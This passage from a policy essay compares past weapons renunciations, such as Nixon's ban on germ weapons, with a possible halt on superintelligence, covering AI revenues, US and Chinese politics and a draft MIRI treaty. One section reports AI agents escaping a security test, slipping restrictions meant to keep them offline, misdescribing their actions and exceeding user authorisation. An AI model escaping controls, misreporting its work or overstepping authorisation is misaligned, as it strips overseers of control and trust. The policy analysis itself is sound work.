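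Article IV of the NPT explicitly protects civilian nuclear power, recognising an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. West Germany, Japan and Italy had worried during the negotiations that the treaty would hold back their reactor industries. Some governments gained or hoped to gain economically by renouncing weapons. Sweden could buy cheap American uranium, Libya regained access to oil equipment, and de Klerk hoped that openness would protect South Africa's nuclear exports.

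This exemption for peaceful nuclear technology had a drawback. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that critics blame the policy of sharing that technology for weapons programs that would not otherwise have existed. Miller's finding that energy programs rarely lead to weapons is evidence against a large effect, but a lawful enrichment plant still adds to a state's latent capacity to build weapons.

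The chemical industry had the most to lose, because some of the substances it makes are also used in weapons. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin, and members may make only small amounts for research, medicine and protection. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, and factories may keep making them if they report their output and accept inspections.

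The chemical industry's main American trade association helped negotiators work out the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention in 1997. The industry stood to lose far more from staying outside the ban than from obeying it, because countries in the convention would stop trading some chemicals with those that had not joined. The association warned that this could cost American firms as much as $600 million a year in exports, about 1 per cent of the industry's total.

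Trager instead argues that the chemical and biological bans were easier to agree on because some powerful countries thought these weapons less effective than others they had. The two explanations are compatible, and low military utility was clearly important to Nixon. But a state can think a technology is useless in war and still refuse to ban it because it earns money.

### A rule for weighing the losses

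A simple rule combines these considerations. A government renounces a weapon when

S + D + R + C > M + I + P

The gains are on the left, where S is the money the state saves on the program, D is the danger it avoids, R is the diplomatic reward, and C is the value of any restraint rivals are likely to show in return. The losses are on the right, where M is military value, I is income, and P is prestige.

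The table applies the rule to an imaginary technology. The units are arbitrary and only the comparisons between them matter.

| | No market | Large market | Large market, with a carve-out | Carve-out that leaves some danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program savings (S) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Danger avoided (D) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Diplomatic reward (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rivals' restraint (C) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
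| **Total gains** | **9** | **9** | **9** | **7** |
| Lost military value (M) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lost income (I) | 0 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Lost prestige (P) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total losses** | **5** | **25** | **7** | **7** |
| Does the state renounce? | Yes | No | Yes | No, the totals are equal |

In this numerical example, the government renounces the weapon when the technology has no market, even though it loses some military value and prestige. If the technology would also earn 20 units, the government keeps it unless the danger avoided by renouncing rises from 3 units to more than 19. An exemption that preserves nine-tenths of the income makes renunciation worthwhile again. The exemption must preserve more than 80 per cent, because the government will renounce only if it loses less than 4 units of income.

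The last column shows how a carve-out can fail. If the permitted uses are themselves dangerous, or make it easy to return to the banned one, the ban removes less danger and may no longer be worth its cost. Negotiators therefore need to permit the uses that bring in most of the income while banning those that pose most of the danger. The chemical schedules come close to doing this. The NPT does it less well, since enrichment plants can supply both reactors and bombs.

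The rule is a simplification because it treats a government as a single person weighing gains and losses. In Sweden, the prime minister, the armed forces and industry each weighed different losses. An industry facing a large loss will also usually lobby harder than a public whose members each gain a little, so a loss of income may have more political influence than its size suggests.

### Did anyone forgo a large income?

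Neither the states that gave up the bomb nor those that kept it had a commercial market for it, so lack of income cannot explain why they chose differently. Researchers need evidence from other technologies to learn how much lost income matters.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because it would harm others. This excludes governments that abandon a weapon because it works badly or endangers their own people, so most of the reasons for the 1969 decision would not count.

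AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the project has investigated, with rough estimates of the value forgone. One is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts thinks it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but scientists and environmental groups have stopped the experiments it would need.

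Another is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Using these trials earlier against covid might have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and between 100,000 and a million lives. The remaining case is nuclear power, which some countries have restricted, losing $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. These are order-of-magnitude guesses, and the group's summary gives a higher cost for restricting nuclear power, tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases.

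AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* credits social norms most, especially when enforceable regulation backs them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal. Regulators also have more reason to block a technology than to approve it, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but hardly notices when they block something good. Opponents of a technology keep citing old disasters for decades.

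The group also found that blocking a technology can make it look less valuable than it would have become. The cost of nuclear plants fell by a steady fraction with each doubling of capacity until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition slowed construction, so builders learned less and costs stopped falling. Someone who compares today's expensive reactors with gas or solar power will underestimate what the restrictions cost.

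AI Impacts acknowledges that it is often unclear who could have captured the value, which is the main objection to its evidence. Nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate. Pfizer and Moderna might have earned little more by selling vaccines two months earlier, since demand was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which earns a utility nothing. In the decision rule, I stands for income that somebody with influence expects to receive. In two of the three cases, that income was probably much smaller than the headline figures.

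Nuclear power is the best example of forgone income. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy gave up its reactors after a referendum in 1987. Germany decided to close its own after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and later agreed to pay its utilities about €2.4 billion in compensation. But the utilities could still sell electricity from coal, gas and wind, so the public bore most of the loss through higher costs and dirtier air. These cases show that democracies will give up valuable technologies, at least when they have a substitute.

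### When a substitute or a market decides the matter

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is a weaker example of governments giving up a profitable product than it first appears. It restricted CFCs, the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and later amendments phased them out. AI Impacts lists CFCs as a plausible case of this kind but has not investigated it. CFCs made up only about 2 per cent of sales at DuPont, the largest producer, which was already working on replacements it could expect to sell. The protocol also exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers for years. Consumers still had refrigerators, and the leading firms kept most of their business.

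By contrast, the United States loosened its controls on encryption as ordinary businesses came to depend on it. From the 1950s it classed encryption as a munition and restricted its export, and these restrictions lasted while the main users were soldiers and spies. Banks then needed encryption for wire transfers, and by the 1990s online shops needed it too, while American software companies complained that they had to sell weaker products abroad. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. Court rulings that treated computer code as speech also weakened the controls.

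Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, surveys restraint more widely in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on technologies that governments or firms delayed, abandoned or never built. Maas has said elsewhere that his list has about 160 candidates, many of which need further study. Most of the weapons in the essay had no civilian buyers. These include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered cruise missiles and Edward Teller's idea for a 10-gigaton bomb.

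Some of the technologies did have a market, but their developers mostly abandoned them for reasons other than danger. English investors ignored mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost that share partly because buyers found petrol cars more masculine. In the early 1990s, the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year program to build "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. These cases show that valuable technologies can stall, but they provide little evidence about whether a government would give up income to avoid a danger.

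According to Maas, states seem to have found it easier to hold back on their own when development took many steps with an uncertain payoff and "no intermediate profitable use cases", when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. He also warns that historians overlook technologies that nobody built, so restraint is probably more common than it seems. That is a fair reason for less pessimism, though investors were probably less eager to fund the projects that were forgotten.

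*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by someone who investigated several of the AI Impacts cases, makes the more hopeful argument that regulation can prevent an invention more easily than it can stop one from spreading. Innovation requires many things at once, including capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit, while copying an existing technology is much easier. If that is right, the best time to forgo a technology is before anyone has built it, when its income is still a forecast.

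### How much money is at stake in AI?

Unlike the weapons, AI already earns a large and growing income. The best figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had to file accounts with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in the whole of 2025 (Mint, *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, 2026) and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). By 31 October its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, had reached $81 billion (Reuters figures from the same filings, in Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*).

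The figures for its rival OpenAI are less certain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes its third-quarter figure to one unnamed person and notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people who put annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

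Neither company makes an operating profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months reflects accounting changes in the value of its financial obligations.

Investment is several times larger than revenue. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to company guidance added up in Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In January they expected to spend about $640 billion. Not all of this is for AI, but AI explains most of the increase. Bank of America estimates that spending by the large cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, as reported in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street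 trema* (2026).

These numbers should not be added together because much of Anthropic's revenue goes to cloud companies for computing, and its $895.4 billion in future commitments includes arrangements with Amazon and Google. Investment is also a cost, and it reflects the income the companies hope to earn, which may be wrong. The four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day in October after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). The same editorial describes how Google's Gemini model is taking users from the company's own search business, so some AI income replaces income Google already had.

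### What a halt would cost beyond today's income

Stopping the development of more powerful AI would not necessarily end the income from AI. If a government let companies keep selling their existing systems, it would give up only the additional income from better ones. Suppose that AI companies earn 100 units a year today. In five years they would earn 400 if development continued, or 180 if it stopped but more businesses adopted the existing systems. By then, banning AI altogether would cost 400 units a year, while halting development would cost 220.

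The size of the real difference depends on how much growth comes from new models. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after customers gave GPT-6.2 a mixed reception, which suggests that new models matter a great deal. But part of that effect comes from competition, since a customer who dislikes one company's model can buy another's. If every company stopped at the same level, none would lose customers for this reason. Existing customers could also keep finding new uses. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year before, but the company had also released better models in that time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from new uses.

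Investors are paying mainly for the additional income. Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualized revenue, although it was making an operating loss. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus describes a future with millions of autonomous collaborators that carry out assignments over weeks. A halt could wipe out much of that value even if every current product stayed on sale, and shareholders would experience this as a loss of wealth they already had. No such group existed in 1969, because nobody had invested in future income from biological weapons.

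The exemption would also be harder to police than the chemical one. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. And companies sell each model on the way to a more powerful one, so the permitted business would keep funding the staff, chips and knowledge needed to resume development.

Delay helped Sweden's leaders give up the bomb. With AI, delay currently makes stopping harder economically, because each year of investment adds lenders, shareholders, suppliers and customers who would lose money if a government halted development.

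## Do the reasons for past renunciations apply to superintelligence?

Most of the conditions that helped governments give up earlier weapons are weak or missing for a state that leads in AI. Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons is the closest comparison, because in 1969 the United States was a leading power that had a working arsenal and did not depend on another state for protection. The table lists six conditions from that decision and the nuclear cases, and shows how far each applies to the United States and China, the two countries whose firms could be first to build superintelligence.

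| Condition | Where it helped before | United States, late 2026 | China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another weapon already does the job | Nixon kept nuclear and chemical weapons | Fails | Fails |
| The owner cannot control the effects | Nixon's advisers could not predict how germs would spread | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| Weaker states would gain most if it spread | Poor states could afford germ weapons | Partly holds | Mostly fails |
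| Leaders can separate it from what they want to keep | Vaccine research and power reactors continued | Partly holds | Partly holds |
| It has few powerful backers | The Joint Chiefs and Armscor put up little fight | Fails | Fails |
| A leader gains politically by stopping | Nixon wanted credit for his decision | Partly holds | Fails |

### Does another weapon already do the job?

Nixon could give up germ weapons with little military loss because nuclear weapons covered the large threats and chemical weapons the smaller ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that superintelligence has no such substitute. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed an AI data company when they wrote it. They call superintelligence "not merely a new weapon" but a way to speed up every later military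 invention.

They describe two levels of advantage. A state might gain a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a rival's power grids and other infrastructure, or far better drones, while both sides' nuclear deterrents stayed intact. Or it might defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent, by tracking submarines and mobile missile launchers or by shooting down whatever the rival fired back. In the second case a government could not argue, as Nixon's advisers did, that its nuclear arsenal would fill the gap, because superintelligence might make that arsenal useless.

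The economic advantage would be just as broad. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) could do the work of skilled employees, so a country with more advanced chips would in effect have more workers. States had no prospect of getting richer from germ weapons.

The military part of this argument is speculative. Nobody has built any of these superweapons, and a missile defence takes much longer to manufacture and deploy than to design, so a lead of a few months might be too short to exploit. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to sabotage any project that seemed close to success, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. Undén used similar reasoning against a Swedish bomb, which he thought would invite a Soviet strike. But even a government that is unsure whether superintelligence would bring dominance may be alarmed at the prospect of a rival having it.

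Existing AI can write software, help analysts and guide drones, so it could substitute for some of the expected benefits of superintelligence, much as Swedish officers were satisfied with aircraft and conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. Existing AI would be enough only for a government that expected its rivals to stop at about the same level.

### Can the owner control it?

In 1969, Nixon's advisers did not know how far germs would spread or how soon the victims would fall ill. James Lewis, in an essay for CEPA, an American think tank, similarly calls biological weapons easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker. With AI, the doubt is whether the system will stay within its owner's instructions.

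In 2026 several AI systems got past limits their developers had set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past restrictions intended to keep it offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then temporarily halted similar work on its most capable models.

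On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had separately found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

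GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent that gives up easily is safe but not very useful. These are a few models from one company, none close to superintelligence, so they cannot establish a general rule, but they show that a developer cannot count on a more capable model being more obedient.

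A weapon that its owner cannot control may have little utility however powerful it is. Suppose an official puts the chance of losing control at p, the benefit if control holds at B, and the damage if it fails at L. The weapon is worth having only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, which means p < B / (B + L)

If the benefit is 100 and the damage 900, the official should refuse the weapon once the risk reaches 10 per cent. If a weapon ten times as powerful multiplies both numbers by ten, the limit is still 10 per cent. With superintelligence, the damage might grow faster than the benefit, since a state can lose everything but can only become so much richer or safer. Commanders have a further reason for caution, because an agent that carries on without permission might start or widen a war that its government was trying to avoid.

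The same formula explains why doubts about control persuaded people so easily in 1969. Germ weapons were slow and of little use in battle, so the benefit B was small. If B is 9 and the damage is still 900, a risk of 1 per cent is already too high, so nobody had to settle whether the agents in the American stockpile could cause an epidemic. With AI the expected benefit is enormous, so an official can take the warnings seriously and still think the risk worth running.

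The size of the risk is also disputed. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. President Trump has called such warnings a "hoax". ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that in September he attributed them to "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". There is no agreed way to measure p for a system that does not exist yet, so officials can choose the estimate that suits their policy.

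Officials may also see loss of control as a fault that engineers will fix. The army could not test germ weapons on people in a real war, while AI companies test their models constantly and find problems before release. OpenAI acted in line with this view when it investigated what had gone wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, kept refining the underlying model, and later released GPT-6.2. Governments have also lived with dangerous weapons by adding safeguards, as Kennedy's officials did when they fitted electronic locks to nuclear warheads. But an AI system, unlike a warhead, can evade its safeguards, as OpenAI's agent did when it got around its network restrictions.

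Chinese leaders have so far worried less about losing control of AI. Chan (2026) argues in *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, that China's AI companies are also trying to use AI to build better AI, but have less computing power and think the point where humans might lose control is a long way off. Policymakers in Beijing seem to agree. Even so, the third version of China's AI safety framework, published in September, lists the dangers of autonomous agents and of systems that could improve themselves, according to Enikos's *Κίνα: Γιατί αρνείται να πατήσει «φρένο» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of a Guardian article. An incident inside a Chinese company could therefore change policymakers' minds more quickly than a warning from an American company.

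### Who would gain if it spread?

The United States had reason to discredit germ weapons in 1969 because poorer countries could afford them. But superintelligence looks likely to benefit the leading countries most, at least at first, because building it would take huge numbers of advanced chips, which few countries have.

The situation changes once someone has built superintelligence, because a thief can copy the model or a company may publish it for anybody to download. Chan notes that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies already have models nearly as powerful as the leading American ones, and that terrorists could use them to plan cyberattacks or design biological weapons. Lewis is less worried about biological weapons, because he thinks AI makes them easier to design but not easier to use. His argument may reassure people about governments, which do not want to infect their own troops,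 but it is less reassuring about a small group whose members do not mind dying.

A leading power that fears this can try to keep powerful AI to itself instead of giving it up. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced chips and guarding finished models against theft while the United States continues to compete. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five nuclear powers from its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. Nixon could hardly have kept germ weapons exclusive to the United States, because other countries could make them too easily.

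Beijing publicly encourages the spread of AI. Xi Jinping has offered to help developing countries build up their AI and has warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Sharing models gains China influence while the United States holds the technical lead, so fear of proliferation is a weak reason for Beijing to renounce superintelligence. It might become a stronger reason if Chinese models were ahead.

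### Can a government separate it from the AI it wants to keep?

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, dropped the term "CBW" so that people would consider chemical and germ weapons separately. President Trump has done nearly the reverse with AI, and now uses "superintelligence" for the AI that American companies already sell. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that people should say "superintelligence" instead of "AI" because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. If voters and officials adopt his usage, a proposal to forgo superintelligence will sound like a proposal to close the whole industry.

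Setting a limit would be difficult even with clearer language. Arms control agreements often depend on numbers that inspectors can check, such as range and payload in an agreement to limit missile exports. Lewis argues that nobody understands AI well enough to set limits that would last. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and developers may not know whether a model has reached it until they have trained and tested it.

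He suggests banning particular uses, such as designing advanced biological weapons with AI, mostly by adding to existing treaties. "AI is not a weapon", he writes. This would keep nearly all the income, but governments could still build superintelligence, so it would not address the fear that a superintelligence might escape control.

Governments could instead draw the line at how companies build AI. They could let companies sell existing models but ban the use of AI to design more powerful ones, a feedback loop that American developers are pursuing. This step is somewhat like uranium enrichment, since a program without it would progress much more slowly. But enrichment takes special machinery that an inspector can recognise, while an AI that writes code for a bank can also write code for the next AI. The line can be drawn in principle, but enforcing it would require much better monitoring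 than governments have now.

### Who wants to continue?

Nobody with much power fought hard for germ weapons in 1969. AI has much stronger supporters, who are rich, have direct access to the president, and already earn billions of dollars from it.

They also spend heavily on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future, a group backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million on the congressional elections of November 2026 to promote light regulation. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent more than $445 million on the elections, though not only on AI. Opponents can stop a bill in the House, the Senate or the White House. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out.

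The industry is more divided than these sums suggest. Public First, which Anthropic partly funds, spent more than $63 million supporting candidates who favour stricter rules, and 10 of its 17 won. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many of those were safe seats. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for slower development. Armscor, which built South Africa's bombs, also lost enthusiasm for them once it saw a future in other products.

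This comparison is limited because Armscor could do without the bomb, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still want to build powerful AI, but more safely and somewhat later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the United States to continue restricting exports of advanced chips to China, so that democracies keep as much of their lead as possible. Even the companies asking for restraint would probably oppose a government that told them to give up building powerful AI.

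In China, the strongest backer of AI development is the state. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that the government regards AI as a core capability for national sovereignty and sees American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to lock in the American lead. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's proposal by criticising those who spread fear and compete unfairly. *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion article in the state newspaper China Daily, assumes that development will continue. A one-party government could overrule its companies more easily than an American president could, but it would first have to change its own position on AI.

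### Would a leader gain by stopping?

American public opinion has become much more cautious about AI. In October, 64 per cent of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent that it was developing too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought it very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In NBC's exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Sweden's leaders faced a similar majority against the bomb when they gave up their nuclear weapons program.

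Americans mostly want a slower pace, though, and few want to give up the technology for good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, asked what American companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until experts could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. According to Elbalad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic report on the same poll, 14 per cent wanted to keep the present pace and 5 per cent to speed up. In the same survey, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in the lead, but 69 per cent said it was important to keep competing with China. Many people evidently hold both opinions, so a leader who stopped development would have to address their concern about competing with China.

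The votes cast in November are harder to interpret than the polls. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped to decide important races, and that Democrats won control of Congress. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) replies that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Cato favours light regulation, but its point is sound, because people may vote against a data centre over noise without opposing superintelligence.

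President Trump has little to gain by changing course. He has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence and would not allow it, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management. His voters are also less worried about AI than other Americans. About half of Republicans think it is developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction.

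A rival or successor to Trump could gain more by forgoing superintelligence. In South Africa and Argentina, new leaders ended weapons programs they had inherited. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, but few think either party would do better, so neither party has an advantage on the issue yet. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, whom some Democrats mention as a presidential candidate for 2028, used his victory speech to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of extinction. But the election winners' promises that NDTV Profit describes concern chatbots, technical standards and tests for nuclear-related risks. These promises fall well short of forgoing superintelligence.

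China's leaders face no comparable pressure. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by an unnamed pollster in which 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. 24ur's *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, a Slovene report of a CNN article, cites a similar finding from an independent firm, Ipsos. In that survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents were excited by AI products, compared with 33 per cent of Americans. Many people in China take national pride in the country's technology. Some respondents may be reluctant to criticise a policy the government supports, but a leader in Beijing who stopped would still be giving up something popular.

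The Communist Party's security is a more likely motive for restraint in China. According to Chan, officials fear that AI could spread forbidden opinions or help start a mass movement strong enough to bring down the party, and companies must already register and test most new public models before release. A system that its developers could not control would threaten the party's hold on information long before it threatened humanity, so Chinese leaders might restrict it for reasons largely unrelated to warnings from American laboratories.

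## Could an AI power renounce alone, or only together with its rivals?

Nixon gave up germ weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and the United States kept to that decision even after learning that the Soviets had cheated. An AI power that gave up superintelligence alone would take a much bigger risk, because a rival that carried on might gain an advantage that no existing weapon could offset.

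### When stopping alone makes sense

A government's decision to stop alone is stable only if, when its rival continues, it is no worse off than if it had continued too. If V is the value a state expects from its own choice and its rival's, the condition is

V(stop, rival continues) ≥ V(continue, rival continues)

A government can stop a weapons program alone even when the weapon would still be useful against its rivals, but its successors will then have a lasting reason to restart the program. By contrast, when the United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, Nixon's advisers thought such weapons were of little use whatever Moscow did.

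If a state stops developing superintelligence while a rival continues, it falls behind and also loses much of the safety it hoped to gain, since a system that escapes its developers in one country could do damage everywhere. By contrast, closing the biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff ended the risk of an accident there, whether or not rivals closed theirs.

A made-up example shows how the choice depends on the size of the danger. Suppose two states are working on superintelligence, and each would lose 1,000 units if either project caused a catastrophe. A state that builds it alone gains 80 units, and the one left behind loses 150. If both build it, neither gets ahead. The table gives one state's expected result.

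| Chance that each project ends in catastrophe | Both stop | Only this state continues | Only the rival continues | Both continue | Best choice for this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | +30 | −200 | −97.5 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
| 10% | 0 | −20 | −250 | −190 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% | 0 | −120 | −350 | −360 | Stop, whatever the rival does |

In the middle row, if both states continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent, for an expected loss of 190 units. A state that stops alone does worse, because it loses 150 units by falling behind and still faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from its rival's project. But if the rival stops, continuing alone yields 80 − 100 = −20 units, which is worse than stopping too.

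A state in the middle row gains 20 units from stopping if its rival also stops, and loses 60 if the rival does not. If it is unsure what the rival will do, it should stop only if it thinks the rival is at least 75 per cent likely to stop too. Verification could provide that confidence. It would not help in the top row, where a state would carry on even if it knew that its rival had stopped, although both would be better off if both stopped.

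Real governments may also disagree about which row they are in. James Lewis argues in his CEPA essay that an agreement needs a shared perception of the risk, which the Cuban Missile Crisis gave American and Soviet leaders. Chinese leaders, who so far worry less about losing control of AI, might keep building even if an American government stopped.

### The agreement MIRI proposes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for states that will stop only together. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superintelligence could kill everyone. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt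 elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for matching the most advanced AI of 2025, and nobody knows how much further away superintelligence is.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce one, members would also stop work that would bring it materially closer.

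The draft's main limit is on the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller ones without permission. Developers could train existing models further, but only up to 10²³ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit is below what companies were already using.

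Companies could keep running their existing models, and the draft encourages narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Like the chemical weapons ban, it would therefore preserve much of the industry's income while forbidding the most dangerous work. But it would stop most of the growth that investors are paying for, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would cost the industry money and require the United States to give up its lead.

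The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. On past trends, the amount needed falls to a third every year. Outside monitored sites, the draft would allow no cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 such chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would need two years to perform 10²⁴. If methods kept improving at the past rate, after four years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days, and inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

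To enforce the limit on computing, intelligence agencies and police would first find the chips that already exist, using sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors in data centres would then check whether the chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors' visits.

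### Is a chip more like uranium or a fermenter?

Monitoring chips has more in common with nuclear inspection than with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised, expensive chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Counting chips may also leave more room for error. Inspectors in South Africa had to look for as little as 55 kilograms of missing uranium, enough for one bomb, while a few dozen missing chips would not be enough to train a leading model with present methods.

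An inspector can test uranium to learn how enriched it is, but the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors would have to learn something about what a company was computing. That could expose commercial or military secrets. The United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001 partly for that reason.

The limits on research would be harder to verify, and the biological treaty is the closer comparison for them. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. They also propose checking that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. The Soviet germ program suggests that interviews can be unreliable, because most of its staff did not know what it was for, and the first important defector came forward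 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty.

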